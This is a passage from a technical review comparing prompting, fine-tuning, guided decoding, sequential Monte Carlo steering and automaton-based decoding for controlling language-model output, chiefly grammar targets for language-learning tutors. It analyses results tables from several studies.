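How often a model met the constraint depended more on the grammatical construction than on the method. No model used "would" in reported speech in more than 7.9% of the cases that required it, while the best rate for negation with "can" was 92.4%. Constructions that were hard for one method were hard for the others too, so Glandorf and colleagues found no reason to use different methods for different kinds of grammar. They suspect that part of the difficulty arose because they paired constructions with conversations at random. A chat about films, for example, may offer no natural place to report what somebody would do.

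GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 on four scales. The last column measures variety as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Method | Appropriateness | Relevance | Richness of content | Correct grammar | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 4.76 | 4.79 | 3.10 | 4.97 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 4.45 | 4.35 | 2.90 | 4.92 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 4.09 | 3.98 | 2.29 | 4.70 | 0.63 |
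| Llama 3, guided | 4.31 | 4.27 | 2.80 | 4.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, hybrid | 3.45 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.13 | 0.64 |

Guided decoding lowered Llama's scores by at most 0.14 points on any scale, fine-tuning lowered them by 0.22 to 0.61, and the hybrid lowered appropriateness and relevance by about a point. The researchers had expected guided decoding to reduce quality more than fine-tuning, because guided decoding interferes with each word separately. They attribute the opposite result to the dialogues used for fine-tuning, whose style the model copied. Among the guided replies, quality did not correlate significantly with the share of constraints met.

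In a second task, the prompt named one to three categories and a level for each, such as superlatives at level B1, and the model could choose the construction. Over 1,500 cases, guided decoding and the hybrid again met the most constraints. The fine-tuned model did only slightly better than the prompted one, though its lead was larger when the prompt named more than one category. It had trained only on prompts that specified exact constructions, whereas guided decoding needed no new training because it could use the existing discriminators for every construction in the category at the right level.

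The fine-tuned model's replies improved on this task and were slightly more appropriate and relevant than the guided ones. Glandorf and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar prompt let the model return to its original style. Stronger control also produced more constructions above the requested level, with rates ranging from 4.7% for GPT-3.5 to 7.7% for the fine-tuned model. This increase was small compared with the gain in constructions at the right level.

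### A second judge for the same replies

The satisfaction rates in the first table come from the study's grammar detectors, which are based on the small language model BERT. The researchers also used these detectors to select the fine-tuning examples, so the detectors influenced some of the texts they scored. The discriminators for guided decoding had the same design as the detectors and learned from the same labelled sentences, cut into prefixes.

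Detector errors could exaggerate the gains from every method except prompting. If a detector wrongly accepted "I would like tea" as reported speech, such sentences would enter the fine-tuning data, the discriminators would steer the model towards them, and the detector would count them as successes. The prompted model would not be pushed towards them in this way.

An inaccurate judge doesn't necessarily change a ranking. Let s be the share of real constructions that the judge recognises, and f the share of cases without the construction in which it reports one anyway. If a method's true satisfaction rate is p, its measured rate is

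s · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (s − f) · p.

If s and f are the same for every method, each measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (s − f). With s at 0.80 and f at 0.05, a true lead of 16 points would appear as 12. The methods stay in the same order as long as s is greater than f, and only errors that differ between methods can change that order.

McCurdy and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rescore the replies from the four versions of Llama, which makes it possible to check for such errors. GPT-5-nano produced none of the replies, and it received the full description of each construction from the English Grammar Profile.

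| Llama 3 version | 1 requested (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) | 6 (%) | Average (%) | Detectors' average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 70.6 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 53.8 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 76.0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 51.5 |
| Guided | 81.6 | 72.2 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 59.3 |
| Hybrid | 86.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 63.7 |

Guided decoding's lead over prompting fell only slightly, from 16.1 points to 15.3, while fine-tuning's fell from 8.3 to 2.4. The hybrid went from 4.4 points ahead of guided decoding to 0.6 behind. It kept a clear lead only when the prompt requested a single construction.

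Guided decoding kept 95% of its lead over prompting, while fine-tuning kept 29%. Errors that affected all methods equally would have shrunk both leads in the same proportion, so at least one judge's errors must vary by method. GPT-5-nano's averages were about ten points higher than the detectors' for the prompted and guided versions, but only about five points higher for the fine-tuned version and the hybrid. The gap between the judges therefore depends on whether the model had been fine-tuned, not on whether discriminators had guided it.

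The fine-tuned model may have learned the detectors' mistakes from its training examples, or the detectors may have missed more constructions in Llama's usual style than in text resembling the dialogues they were trained on. Both explanations fit the figures. Either way, the overlap between the detectors and the discriminators, which is more worrying, seems not to have inflated guided decoding's result much.

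Fine-tuning's 2.4-point lead over prompting could be due to chance, as could the 0.6-point difference between guided decoding and the hybrid. The 15-point gap between guided decoding and prompting is far too large for that. The published rates for three, four and six constructions are consistent with samples of only 100 replies each. A rough calculation that treats every requested construction as an independent trial gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for the difference between two averages.

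GPT-5-nano may also misjudge grammar. McCurdy and colleagues compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and their judgements matched 94.5% of the time. Eleven people also looked for the target grammar in a sample of 99 texts. They found it slightly less often than GPT-5-nano did, but the overall trends were similar. Both checks used texts from McCurdy and colleagues' own system, not the 2025 replies, and the comparison with Claude covered only the five easier constructions from the tutoring experiment.

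GPT-5-nano was stricter than the POLKE program when it rescored the tutors' replies, so it is not simply lenient. The true satisfaction rates in the grammar study remain uncertain, but guided decoding scored well above prompting with two different judges. GPT-3.5's replies were not rescored, so its comparison with Llama relies only on the detectors.

Fine-tuning's weak result may be due more to the small training set than to the method. The set had at most 14,500 examples, up to 500 for each of 29 constructions. Zhou and colleagues trained InstructCTG on millions of examples, and it was competitive with decoding methods.

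### Prompting ahead of guided decoding

Ashok and Póczos compared prompting with guided decoding on a different set of tasks. They assembled ConGenBench, 17 datasets for testing controlled generation, and used part of it to compare nine methods and baselines. Their main model was Mistral 7B Instruct, which had general instruction training but no further training for the individual constraints.

In most tasks, the model had to continue a short text. The zero-shot prompt (a prompt without examples) added instructions such as "Continue the text" and "Make the output nontoxic". The few-shot prompt also included two worked examples. The researchers didn't try to improve the wording of either prompt.

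The guided methods included FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic A\*esque, which looks ahead by generating trial continuations. The researchers trained the classifiers for FUDGE and NeuroLogic on text from the model they wanted to control. That model wrote three continuations for each of 10,000 openings, and GPT-3.5 labelled whether each continuation met the constraint. For the topic task, which had only 20 openings, the model wrote 50 continuations of each.

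The human evaluation used 50 openings for each task except topic, which had 20. Each method produced one text per opening, and the table shows the average of three crowd workers' scores out of 10. The researchers rejected work from anyone who gave implausible scores to a few obvious examples. The first author wrote the human texts, and the last column gives the average standard deviation across all methods and models.

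| Constraint | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Human | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 0.43 |
| Positive | 8.11 | 7.69 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 | 0.51 |
| About world news | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 | 0.38 |
| Sensationalist | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 | 0.33 |
| Exciting | 7.53 | 7.55 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 | 0.46 |

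The zero-shot prompt scored higher than FUDGE on all five constraints, although the two were nearly tied on sensationalism. Workers rated the prompted texts about as fluent as FUDGE's or more fluent, so fluency doesn't explain the result. Prompting also scored close to the human author on every constraint.

These averages don't measure how often each method meets the constraint. If the standard deviation describes variation between texts and the scores are roughly normal, a FUDGE text would score better on toxicity than a prompted text about one time in five. With 50 texts per method, a gap of 0.51 in the averages would still be hard to attribute to chance.

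Some of the prompted model's texts may have scored well without doing the task. The appendix prints four of its zero-shot continuations from the toxicity and sentiment tasks, and two of them don't continue the text. For an obscene opening, the prompted model's output was an apology and an offer to discuss something else, while FUDGE and NeuroLogic continued the opening in similar language. For "A lot of drivers put a", the prompted model's output was "Sure, I'd be happy to help."

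Such replies are harmless and cheerful, so they can score well on the constraint. If every refusal scored 10 for non-toxicity, refusals in about a fifth of FUDGE's texts would be enough to raise its average from 7.35 to 7.86. Workers also recorded whether each text completed the task, but the published averages cover only the constraint and fluency.

Refusals can't explain prompting's success on word counts, which a program checked. Ashok and Póczos set ten length requirements on each of five collections of openings, and compared prompting with NeuroLogic instead of FUDGE. As a baseline, they generated a range of candidates without an instruction and picked the one that best met the requirement. The results for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings from web pages, show the pattern:

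| Required length | Best uninstructed candidate (%) | Zero-shot prompt (%) | NeuroLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 words | 2 | 72 | 5 |
| 5–10 words | 2 | 68 | 9 |
| Exactly 5 words | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Exactly 10 words | 0 | 14 | 9 |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 6 | 88 | 50 |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 62 | 92 | 100 |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 78 | 88 | 96 |

Across the five collections, prompting did better in 22 of the 25 comparisons on word counts, while NeuroLogic did better in 18 of the 25 on sentence counts. Prompting was still unreliable for exact lengths. Prompting for exactly five words succeeded 12% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, and the rate ranged from 0% to 34% across the collections. GPT-5.5 and other leading models have since become much better at producing exact lengths.

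The study also required exactly one noun, exactly two verbs or no pronouns. No method ever met the noun or verb requirement, and all of them avoided pronouns at least 94% of the time. These results are too similar to show which method works best. The checking program may also have been faulty, because one that overlooked most nouns, verbs and pronouns would give nearly the same scores.

### Do the types of constraint explain the disagreement?

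Chat models get extensive training in polite, inoffensive writing, but few users ask for a superlative at level B1. Prompting might therefore succeed on familiar styles, while guided decoding might do better on unusual grammar.

Familiarity affects how much guided decoding can add. On toxicity, the prompted Mistral was only 0.06 points behind the human author, which left almost no room for improvement. In the grammar study, the prompted Llama missed about half the requested constructions. But a lack of room doesn't explain why FUDGE scored lower than prompting, because it would produce a tie.

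The length tests also count against this explanation. An exact word count was unusual and difficult for Mistral, yet NeuroLogic usually did worse on it than prompting. In the grammar study, guided decoding failed on the constructions that were hardest for prompting. How difficult a constraint is for a prompted model therefore does not reliably predict whether guided decoding will do better.

### Do the judges explain it?

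Ashok and Póczos used human raters for style, whereas the grammar study used classifiers and a language model. People might notice flaws in guided texts that programs don't detect. However, guided decoding did best in a third study, which used human judges.

Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, built a Japanese conversation partner from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and compared four ways to keep its replies easy enough for the learner. The first was a basic prompt that described the learner's level in a few words. The second was a detailed prompt that added a fuller description of that level, a sample dialogue and 100 familiar expressions. The third generated five replies and chose the one whose vocabulary looked easiest. The fourth used FUDGE, with a discriminator trained on Japanese web sentences graded by difficulty.

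Six university students spoke with all four versions, in shuffled order and without knowing which was which. After each reply, they marked the words they didn't know and said whether they had understood the overall meaning. They also rated how natural each conversation was.

| Version | Replies understood (%) | Unknown words (%) | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 39.4 | 17.2 | 5.67 |
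| Detailed prompt | 58.3 | 11.0 | 6.50 |
| Easiest of five replies | 58.3 | 12.1 | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3 | 8.0 | 7.33 |

Each student judged six replies per version, for a total of 36 per version. They understood 30 of the replies from FUDGE and 21 from the detailed prompt, a difference of nine. That difference is less certain than it looks because replies to the same student aren't independent. Individual ratings also varied widely.

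A larger automatic test put FUDGE and the two prompts in the same order, but with much smaller gaps. In 75 simulated conversations, 15.7% of words were above the target level with the basic prompt, 14.4% with the detailed prompt and 13.3% with FUDGE at the strength used in the human study. A stronger setting reduced this to 11.9%, but raising the strength further soon made the text less fluent. GPT-4 Turbo with the "easiest of five" method reached 13.1%, so a different model could do about as well without a discriminator.

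FUDGE also kept the difficulty level steady over the six turns, whereas the prompted versions drifted towards harder Japanese. Ashok and Póczos tested only single continuations, so this advantage of guided decoding could not have appeared in their comparison. The evidence from Jin and colleagues is limited, but it shows that human judges do not always prefer prompting.

However, classifiers can favour steered models. Lorandi and Belz re-evaluated twelve systems, including trained, guided and prompted ones, with three classifiers for each attribute. Prior CTG, a trained system, steers GPT-2 Medium by putting learned vectors before the input. GeDi reweights the tokens of GPT-2 XL using a second trained model, which compares the desired attribute with its opposite. The prompted models were Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, both far larger than any GPT-2. Each figure is the average share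 of texts that the classifiers accepted.

| System | Method | Sentiment (%) | Topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Trained vectors | 92.6 | 84.3 |
| GeDi | Guided decoding | 91.2 | 84.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Instruction | 90.7 | 55.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Instruction and two examples | 82.1 | 51.1 |
| Falcon 40B | Instruction | 79.8 | 45.9 |
| Falcon 40B | Instruction and two examples | 65.8 | 39.0 |

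The best steered systems and Llama 2 scored nearly the same on sentiment but differed by about 28 points on topic. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into world, sports, business, and science or technology, and one came from the developers of Prior CTG. A text can be about business without resembling an AG News business article, so some of the gap may reflect style rather than topic.

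People gave the opposite verdict when Ashok and Póczos asked them about world news, rating the prompted Mistral at 7.89 and FUDGE at 7.14. The systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that the kind of judge can affect which method appears better.

Guided systems also differ greatly. DExperts scored 50.4% on sentiment in Lorandi and Belz's test, no better than guessing between positive and negative. Its developers had reported 94% for positive steering from neutral openings. A drop that large may come partly from how the system ran in the new test, not only from stricter scoring. Either way, one system's result is weak evidence about guided decoding in general.

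### Did guided decoding replace the instruction?

In the grammar study, guided decoding supplemented the instruction, since every version of Llama had the constructions in its prompt.

Ashok and Póczos appear to have compared prompting with guided decoding that used no constraint instruction. Their appendix lists constraint instructions for the zero-shot and few-shot prompts but none for FUDGE or NeuroLogic. The toxicity scores support this reading. FUDGE scored 7.38 with the base version of Mistral and 7.35 with the instruction-tuned version, and NeuroLogic scored 7.42 and 7.48. If the prompts had asked for non-toxic text, the instruction-tuned version should have had a clear advantage.

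In symbols, the grammar study compared

p(x | instruction) with p(x | instruction) · h,

where h stands for the discriminator's influence, while Ashok and Póczos seem to have compared

p(x | instruction) with p(x) · h.

Both rankings can then be correct, because an imperfect discriminator may change a model's output less than an instruction does and still improve on the instruction.

The length results show that an instruction can matter so much because it makes suitable continuations more probable from the start. Without one, Mistral almost never stopped after a few words, and even the best of several candidates had one to five words only 2% of the time. NeuroLogic raised this only to 5%, because it can choose only among continuations that are already fairly probable under the model. The model often wrote two or three sentences without being asked, and for that length NeuroLogic raised the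 rate to nearly 100%. In the grammar study, the instruction alone already produced about half of the requested constructions before the discriminators were applied.

The quality of the guidance also differed. Glandorf and colleagues got reliable grammar classifiers only from hand-curated examples, and they tuned the strength of guidance on their own task. In the other study, GPT-3.5 supplied the labels, and people scored the results by their own ideas of what is toxic or exciting. That study's first author chose the decoding settings by reading five sample outputs for each option on the sentiment task. Guided decoding might have done better with more careful tuning, even without an instruction.

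Neither study tested this explanation directly by running guided decoding both with and without the instruction. The tutors in Jin and colleagues' simulated conversations all had a prompt that set the scene, so FUDGE probably supplemented an instruction there too, and it again did better than prompting alone. For a model that can follow instructions, the practical comparison is therefore between an instruction alone and an instruction with guidance, and the guidance helped in both studies of that kind.

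## Can better search or a stronger model change that ranking?

Guided decoding did best in the grammar study even though its decoder could never undo a token. If the discriminator scores "usually" too highly after "On Sundays I", the decoder writes "usually" and must continue from it. A decoder that writes several drafts at once can drop the bad ones. McCurdy and colleagues tried this on the same dialogues, and with eight or more drafts their system met more of the constraints than any of the 2025 methods. But when they tested the whole English Grammar Profile, a leading model given only an instruction did better than the steered model.

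### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

The method is called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). Statisticians have long used it for problems such as locating a robot from noisy sensor readings. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed using it to steer language models.

Suppose a reply must contain "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, and the decoder keeps eight candidates. Each starts as an empty reply with a weight of 1. The decoder then repeats three steps:

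1. **Extend.** Each candidate draws its next token at random from the base model's probabilities.
2. **Weight.** A program or classifier scores each longer prefix, and the decoder multiplies the candidate's weight by the new score divided by the old one.
3. **Resample.** If a few candidates hold most of the weight, the decoder draws eight new candidates from the old ones, in proportion to their weights, and makes the weights equal again. Heavy candidates get copied and light ones tend to disappear.

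Suppose a prefix scores 0.1 without "enjoy" and 1 with it. The first of the eight candidates to include "enjoy" then has ten times the weight of each of the others. That is 10/17 of the total weight, so resampling produces 4.7 copies of it on average. The copies continue separately, so one might add "cycling" and another "a long breakfast".

McCurdy and colleagues resample when the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls below half the number of candidates. Here it is 289/107, or 2.7, which is below the threshold of 4, so they resample. When a candidate is complete, the decoder replaces its prefix score with the full check φ, which gives a text that fails a weight of zero. The system then returns the candidate with the highest weight.

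### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Let ĥ be the prefix score and q the distribution from which the decoder draws token v. The general rule for updating a weight is

new weight = old weight × [p(v | prefix) / q(v | prefix)] × [ĥ(prefix + v) / ĥ(prefix)].

In the example above, q is the base model p, so the first ratio is 1. Without resampling, the intermediate scores cancel over the whole text, whatever their values, and leave φ(x) divided by a constant. Bad scores therefore waste candidates but don't change the distribution that the weighted texts approximate, whereas in FUDGE they change the distribution it samples from.

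The two methods share an ideal. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best prefix score is the average of φ over the base model's possible continuations, which is h, the exact future discriminator.

SMC can also use FUDGE's reweighted probabilities as q. The update is then the sum of the products at the current step divided by the score of the previous prefix. If all the scores are exact, the sum equals the previous score, so every weight stays the same and a single candidate is enough. The weights correct for a wrong score one token later.

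Suppose again that the discriminator scores "usually" at 0.60 when the correct value is 0.20, and that all later scores are exact. Out of 100 candidates, about 68 will continue with "usually". At the next token, the products for those candidates sum to 0.20. This is a third of the 0.60 that led the decoder to choose them, so their weights fall to a third of what they were.

| Next token | Candidates out of 100 | Weight one token later | Share of total weight |
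|---|---|---|---|
| like | 7 | 1 | 0.13 |
| enjoy | 25 | 1 | 0.46 |
| usually | 68 | 1/3 | 0.41 |

The last column matches the probabilities that exact scores would have given. A single FUDGE pass with the same mistake would have stayed with "usually" 68% of the time.

Weights can also correct a hard mask, as *GrammarRL* (2026) explains. In the three-digit example, the mask produces 100 half the time and each of the other two texts a quarter of the time. After a first 1, the mask allows only 0 for the second and third digits. The base model gives 0 half its probability each time, so the weight of 100 is halved twice, to 1/4. The texts 010 and 001 each have only one forced digit, so each has a weight of 1/2. Multiplying frequency by weight gives 1/8 for each text, so all three have equal shares, as in the target. The correction takes extra computation because the decoder has to generate and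 resample several texts to get one.

### How many candidates does it take?

Eight texts give only a rough picture of a distribution over all possible texts, and the picture improves as the number grows. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a limit on the error when SMC draws its tokens from the base model:

error ≤ H · √(C · (1 + D) / N).

The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the output distribution and the target give to the same set of texts. H is the length in tokens, and N is the number of candidates. C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token, and D measures how far the prefix scores are from h. Using four times as many candidates halves the limit on the error, and prefix scores closer to h also lower it.

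The formula shows what helps but is of little use for estimating how many candidates a real task needs. For a 30-token reply with perfect scores and C = 2, it guarantees nothing until N exceeds 1,800, whereas McCurdy and colleagues got large gains with eight candidates.

Golowich and colleagues also found that even when every score is exact, SMC that draws from the base model needs a number of candidates that grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. They fixed this by accepting or rejecting each new token according to its score, which makes one candidate enough when the scores are exact.

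On a set of mathematics problems, SMC with 32 candidates was more accurate on most problems than picking the best of 32 complete answers. But more accurate prefix scores didn't make the answers more accurate, and less accurate scores often went with better results. The results in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula et al., 2025) are more encouraging. SMC let small open models beat models more than eight times larger, and the gains came with a closer approximation to the target.

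SMC can discard a candidate but can't revise one, so if all eight candidates have already used too many words, copying the best of them doesn't help. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (Patel and Damiano, 2026) reports the same problem with beam search, which also keeps a limited number of candidates. When used to label the parts of genes, beam search sometimes ended with no valid labelling.

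Other search methods can backtrack, returning to an earlier point to try another branch. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) compares six methods for generating code, three of which can backtrack, and concludes that none is best for every task and budget.

### Short programs in place of discriminators

For each grammar point in the tutoring experiment, McCurdy and colleagues used a quick text search as the prefix score and a parser as the final check. For the past simple, the search looks for words ending in "-ed" or common forms such as "went" and "got". Writing these checks took no labelled examples or training. Other signals can fill the same role. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues combined SMC with a tagger that checks each token against a required sentence structure.

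The first experiment used the five grammar points of Ribeiro-Flucht and colleagues, with five conversation topics for each and five runs per topic. With the detailed template prompt, Qwen 2 0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, used the target grammar in 58% of its replies. With eight candidates, it did so in 98%.

Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. To measure how much, McCurdy and colleagues also ran a version without the prefix scores. It generated the same number of complete replies and kept only those that passed the final check.

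| Candidates | Qwen 2 0.5B, steered (%) | Qwen 2 0.5B, retrying only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 36.0 |
| 4 | 95 | 69.6 |
| 8 | 98 | 82.4 |
| 32 | – | 91.2 |

Steering with four candidates did better than retrying with 32, so the prefix scores greatly reduced the sampling this model needed. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the two columns differ even with one candidate, when there is nothing to resample. That gap probably comes from the scoring. If the program rejected every retried text, the run counted as a failure, even if the judge, GPT-5-nano, would have found the construction in one of them. The scoring may also explain part of the 16-point gap at eight candidates.

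The benefit also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.8% with the template and one attempt, and 94.4% with eight attempts, so the prefix scores could add almost nothing.

Human raters confirmed the trend. In a small sample of Qwen's replies, they found the target in 34.8% with one candidate, 80.3% with four and 98.5% with 16. Raters in a separate survey also found the replies more appropriate with more candidates, scoring them 2.33 out of 5 with one and 3.59 with 16.

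McCurdy and colleagues point out that Qwen's 98% exceeds the best earlier result, 96.3% from Llama 3.3 70B, a model 140 times as large. The comparison favors Qwen because Llama had to use the target in every reply of a longer exercise, while Qwen wrote only one reply per conversation, from a slightly different prompt. The new version of the task seems easier, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8% on it with one attempt, compared with 77.6% on the original replies with the same judge. In addition, the 96.3% is the POLKE program's score, and GPT-5-nano scored the same replies at 85.8%.

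The small and medium models give a more even comparison on the new task, where eight candidates from Qwen 2 0.5B did slightly better than one from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 16 times as many weights. So extra computation during generation can replace a larger model when the constraints are easy.

SMC can also combine several checks. McCurdy and colleagues added a rule that allowed only about 3,400 word forms suitable for A2 learners. With four candidates, this lowered Qwen's score from 95% to 85%, and using eight raised it to 94%.

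### The 2025 dialogues again

The second experiment reused the 1,322 test cases from the study by Glandorf and colleagues. McCurdy and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the checks for all 29 constructions instead of writing them by hand. This technique comes from *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025). For each construction, GPT-5.4 read a description, wrote a program and tested it by steering Llama 3.1 8B. If the resulting text lacked the construction, GPT-5.4 could rewrite the program up to five times.

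The researchers then used a script to fix common coding errors and rewrote the programs for eight constructions that had scored poorly in early runs. If those runs used the test dialogues, the rewriting would have given SMC some advantage.

The table below shows satisfaction rates according to GPT-5-nano and quality ratings, from 1 to 5, according to GPT-4o. McCurdy and colleagues printed the 2025 quality scores under the wrong headings, so guided decoding appears to score 2.80 for grammar in their table. The scores below are in the right columns.

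| Llama 8B version | 1 requested (%) | 6 requested (%) | Average (%) | Appropriateness | Relevance | Richness of content | Correct grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted (2025) | 70.6 | 42.0 | 53.8 | 4.45 | 4.35 | 2.90 | 4.92 |
| Fine-tuned (2025) | 76.0 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 4.09 | 3.98 | 2.29 | 4.70 |
| Guided (2025) | 81.6 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 4.31 | 4.27 | 2.80 | 4.87 |
| Hybrid (2025) | 86.5 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 3.45 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.13 |
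| SMC, 1 candidate | 63.1 | 38.2 | 49.2 | 4.12 | 4.20 | 3.11 | 4.56 |
| SMC, 8 candidates | 82.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 3.94 | 4.04 | 3.05 | 4.46 |
| SMC, 32 candidates | 86.6 | 68.2 | 78.1 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 3.03 | 4.50 |

With eight candidates, SMC led guided decoding by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. With 32, it led by 9 points, which is too much to be due to chance. That lead was about 14 points when the prompt requested two or four constructions, but only 3 when it requested six. Even with 32 candidates, few replies can have contained all six constructions. If each appeared independently 68.2% of the time, all six would appear in 10% of replies.

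SMC kept several candidates and also replaced the trained discriminators with programs and a parser. McCurdy and colleagues didn't run the 2025 discriminators with several candidates, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better search and how much from better checks.

It also doesn't show how much the prefix scores added to plain retrying, because the retrying results for this task cover only smaller models and use a stricter measure, which counts a success only if some reply passed every check. Still, retrying with a reliable final check accomplishes a good deal by itself. Llama 3.2 1B rose on that measure from 19.1% with one attempt to 42.0% with eight and 55.7% with 32.

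Those results also show that extra attempts can't always make up for a weak model. Qwen 2 0.5B succeeded in 37.1% of cases with 32 attempts, a lower rate than Llama 3.2 1B achieved with eight.

SMC with 32 candidates scored lower than guided decoding on appropriateness, relevance and grammar, but higher on richness. Most of the grammar gap was present with one candidate, before any steering. Going from one candidate to 32 lowered the four quality scores by 0.06 to 0.18, about as much as guided decoding lowered them from its own starting point. All the SMC versions scored well above the hybrid.

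A reply can contain a construction that doesn't fit. For example, one reply steered towards three constructions includes "I never thought he would get caught, didn't he?"

In a small sample with 32 candidates and six requested constructions, human raters found 60.1% of the constructions and GPT-5-nano found 66.7%. The human raters also found more constructions with 32 candidates than with two, whether the prompt requested one, three or six.

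### A stronger model with a plain instruction

The third experiment covered the whole English Grammar Profile. GPT-5.4 wrote usable programs for 1,218 of the 1,222 skills, and the programs steered Llama 3.1 8B with 16 candidates. McCurdy and colleagues compared the results with GPT-5.4's output when they simply asked it once for each construction.

The prompted GPT-5.4 clearly outperformed the steered Llama. It succeeded 95.4% of the time at level A1, compared with 88.7% for Llama. The rates were 97.3% and 81.2% at A2, 96.6% and 72.2% at B2, 93.8% and 80.1% at C1, and 95.8% and 74.6% at C2. GPT-5-nano judged both models' outputs. It is also an OpenAI model, so it may interpret some ambiguous skills the same way as GPT-5.4, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of up to 24 points.

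The steered Llama roughly matched GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, which scored 84.1% at A1 and 73.8% at C2 with prompting alone. It is unclear how much steering contributed to this result, because the comparison did not include an unsteered Llama. In the dialogue experiment, steering with 16 candidates raised Llama's rate for single constructions from 63.1% to 84.5%.

An instruction is now the better choice for a developer who can use a leading model and needs one construction per reply. OpenAI itself now has a better model than GPT-5.4. Steering is still useful when the model has to be small, for instance to run offline on a learner's phone. A leading model can then write the checking programs once for the small model to reuse.

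Steering may also still be useful for long lists of constraints. McCurdy and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 on the lists of up to six constructions. If it met each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all six 74% of the time, far more often than the steered Llama. But Vasileva found that models meet each constraint less often as the list grows, so the real figure could be much lower.

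### Exact forecasts from a simpler model

Prompting cannot guarantee compliance, and SMC can end with every candidate failing the final check. Some decoders always comply with constraints that a simple enough program can express. Zhang, Kung and colleagues describe one, Ctrl-G, in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. Like TRACE, it uses a hidden Markov model that imitates the language model to calculate how likely the output is to comply.

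The constraint is a finite automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Three states are enough to require the phrase "gets cold". The machine starts in state A and moves to B when it reads "gets". From B, it moves to C if the next word is "cold", stays in B if it is "gets" again, and returns to A otherwise. Once the machine reaches C it stays there, and a text complies if the machine ends in C.

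Before generation starts, Ctrl-G calculates the chance of success by working backwards from the last token. With no tokens left, the chance is 1 in state C and 0 in A and B. With one token left, it is the average of those values over the possible next tokens, weighted by the hidden Markov model's probabilities. Repeating this step gives the chance of success for every combination of automaton state, hidden state and number of tokens remaining. The calculation is feasible because that chance depends only on this combination, however long the prefix is.

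During generation, the decoder uses these values to score each possible next token. The same hidden Markov model works for every constraint, whereas FUDGE needs a new discriminator for each.

Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G with a hard mask on sentences that had to end with "in the park". Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park", while the mask attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment. On CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence containing given words, Ctrl-G used all the words 100% of the time, NeuroLogic A\*esque 98.8% and FUDGE 47.0%, all with GPT-2 Large. Required words suit an automaton perfectly, so this result doesn't extend to constraints such as tone, which suit FUDGE better.

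An inaccurate hidden Markov model affects which complying text Ctrl-G writes and how natural it sounds, but not whether it complies. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves compliance for a related decoder, assuming that at least one token has a positive probability at every step. At the last token, the score is exactly 1 if the text complies and 0 if it doesn't, so the decoder can't choose a failing token.

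The guarantee covers only what the automaton checks. An automaton that looks for "enjoy" followed by a word ending in "-ing" would accept "I enjoy something", which McCurdy and colleagues needed a parser to exclude. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to automata with a stack, a form of memory that lets them check more, such as whether opening and closing brackets match at any depth.

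*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for planning a robot's actions, shows how much depends on the choice of rules. A plan must be well formed, and its actions must be possible in the order given, so a robot has to open the dishwasher before putting a plate in it. A single automaton for both kinds of rule would have about 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory. Meta-Ctrl instead uses one automaton for the tokens within an action and another for the sequence of actions, which together need only 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. The split loses nothing as long as each action can be written in only one way.

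They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 simulated household tasks:

| Rules enforced | Plans that ran to completion (%) | Subgoals reached (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Format of actions | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Format and order of actions | 100 | 70.5 | 47.0 |

Enforcing only the format barely helped, because most of the model's plans were already well formed. Adding the rules about order made every plan executable, but more than half still didn't complete the task.

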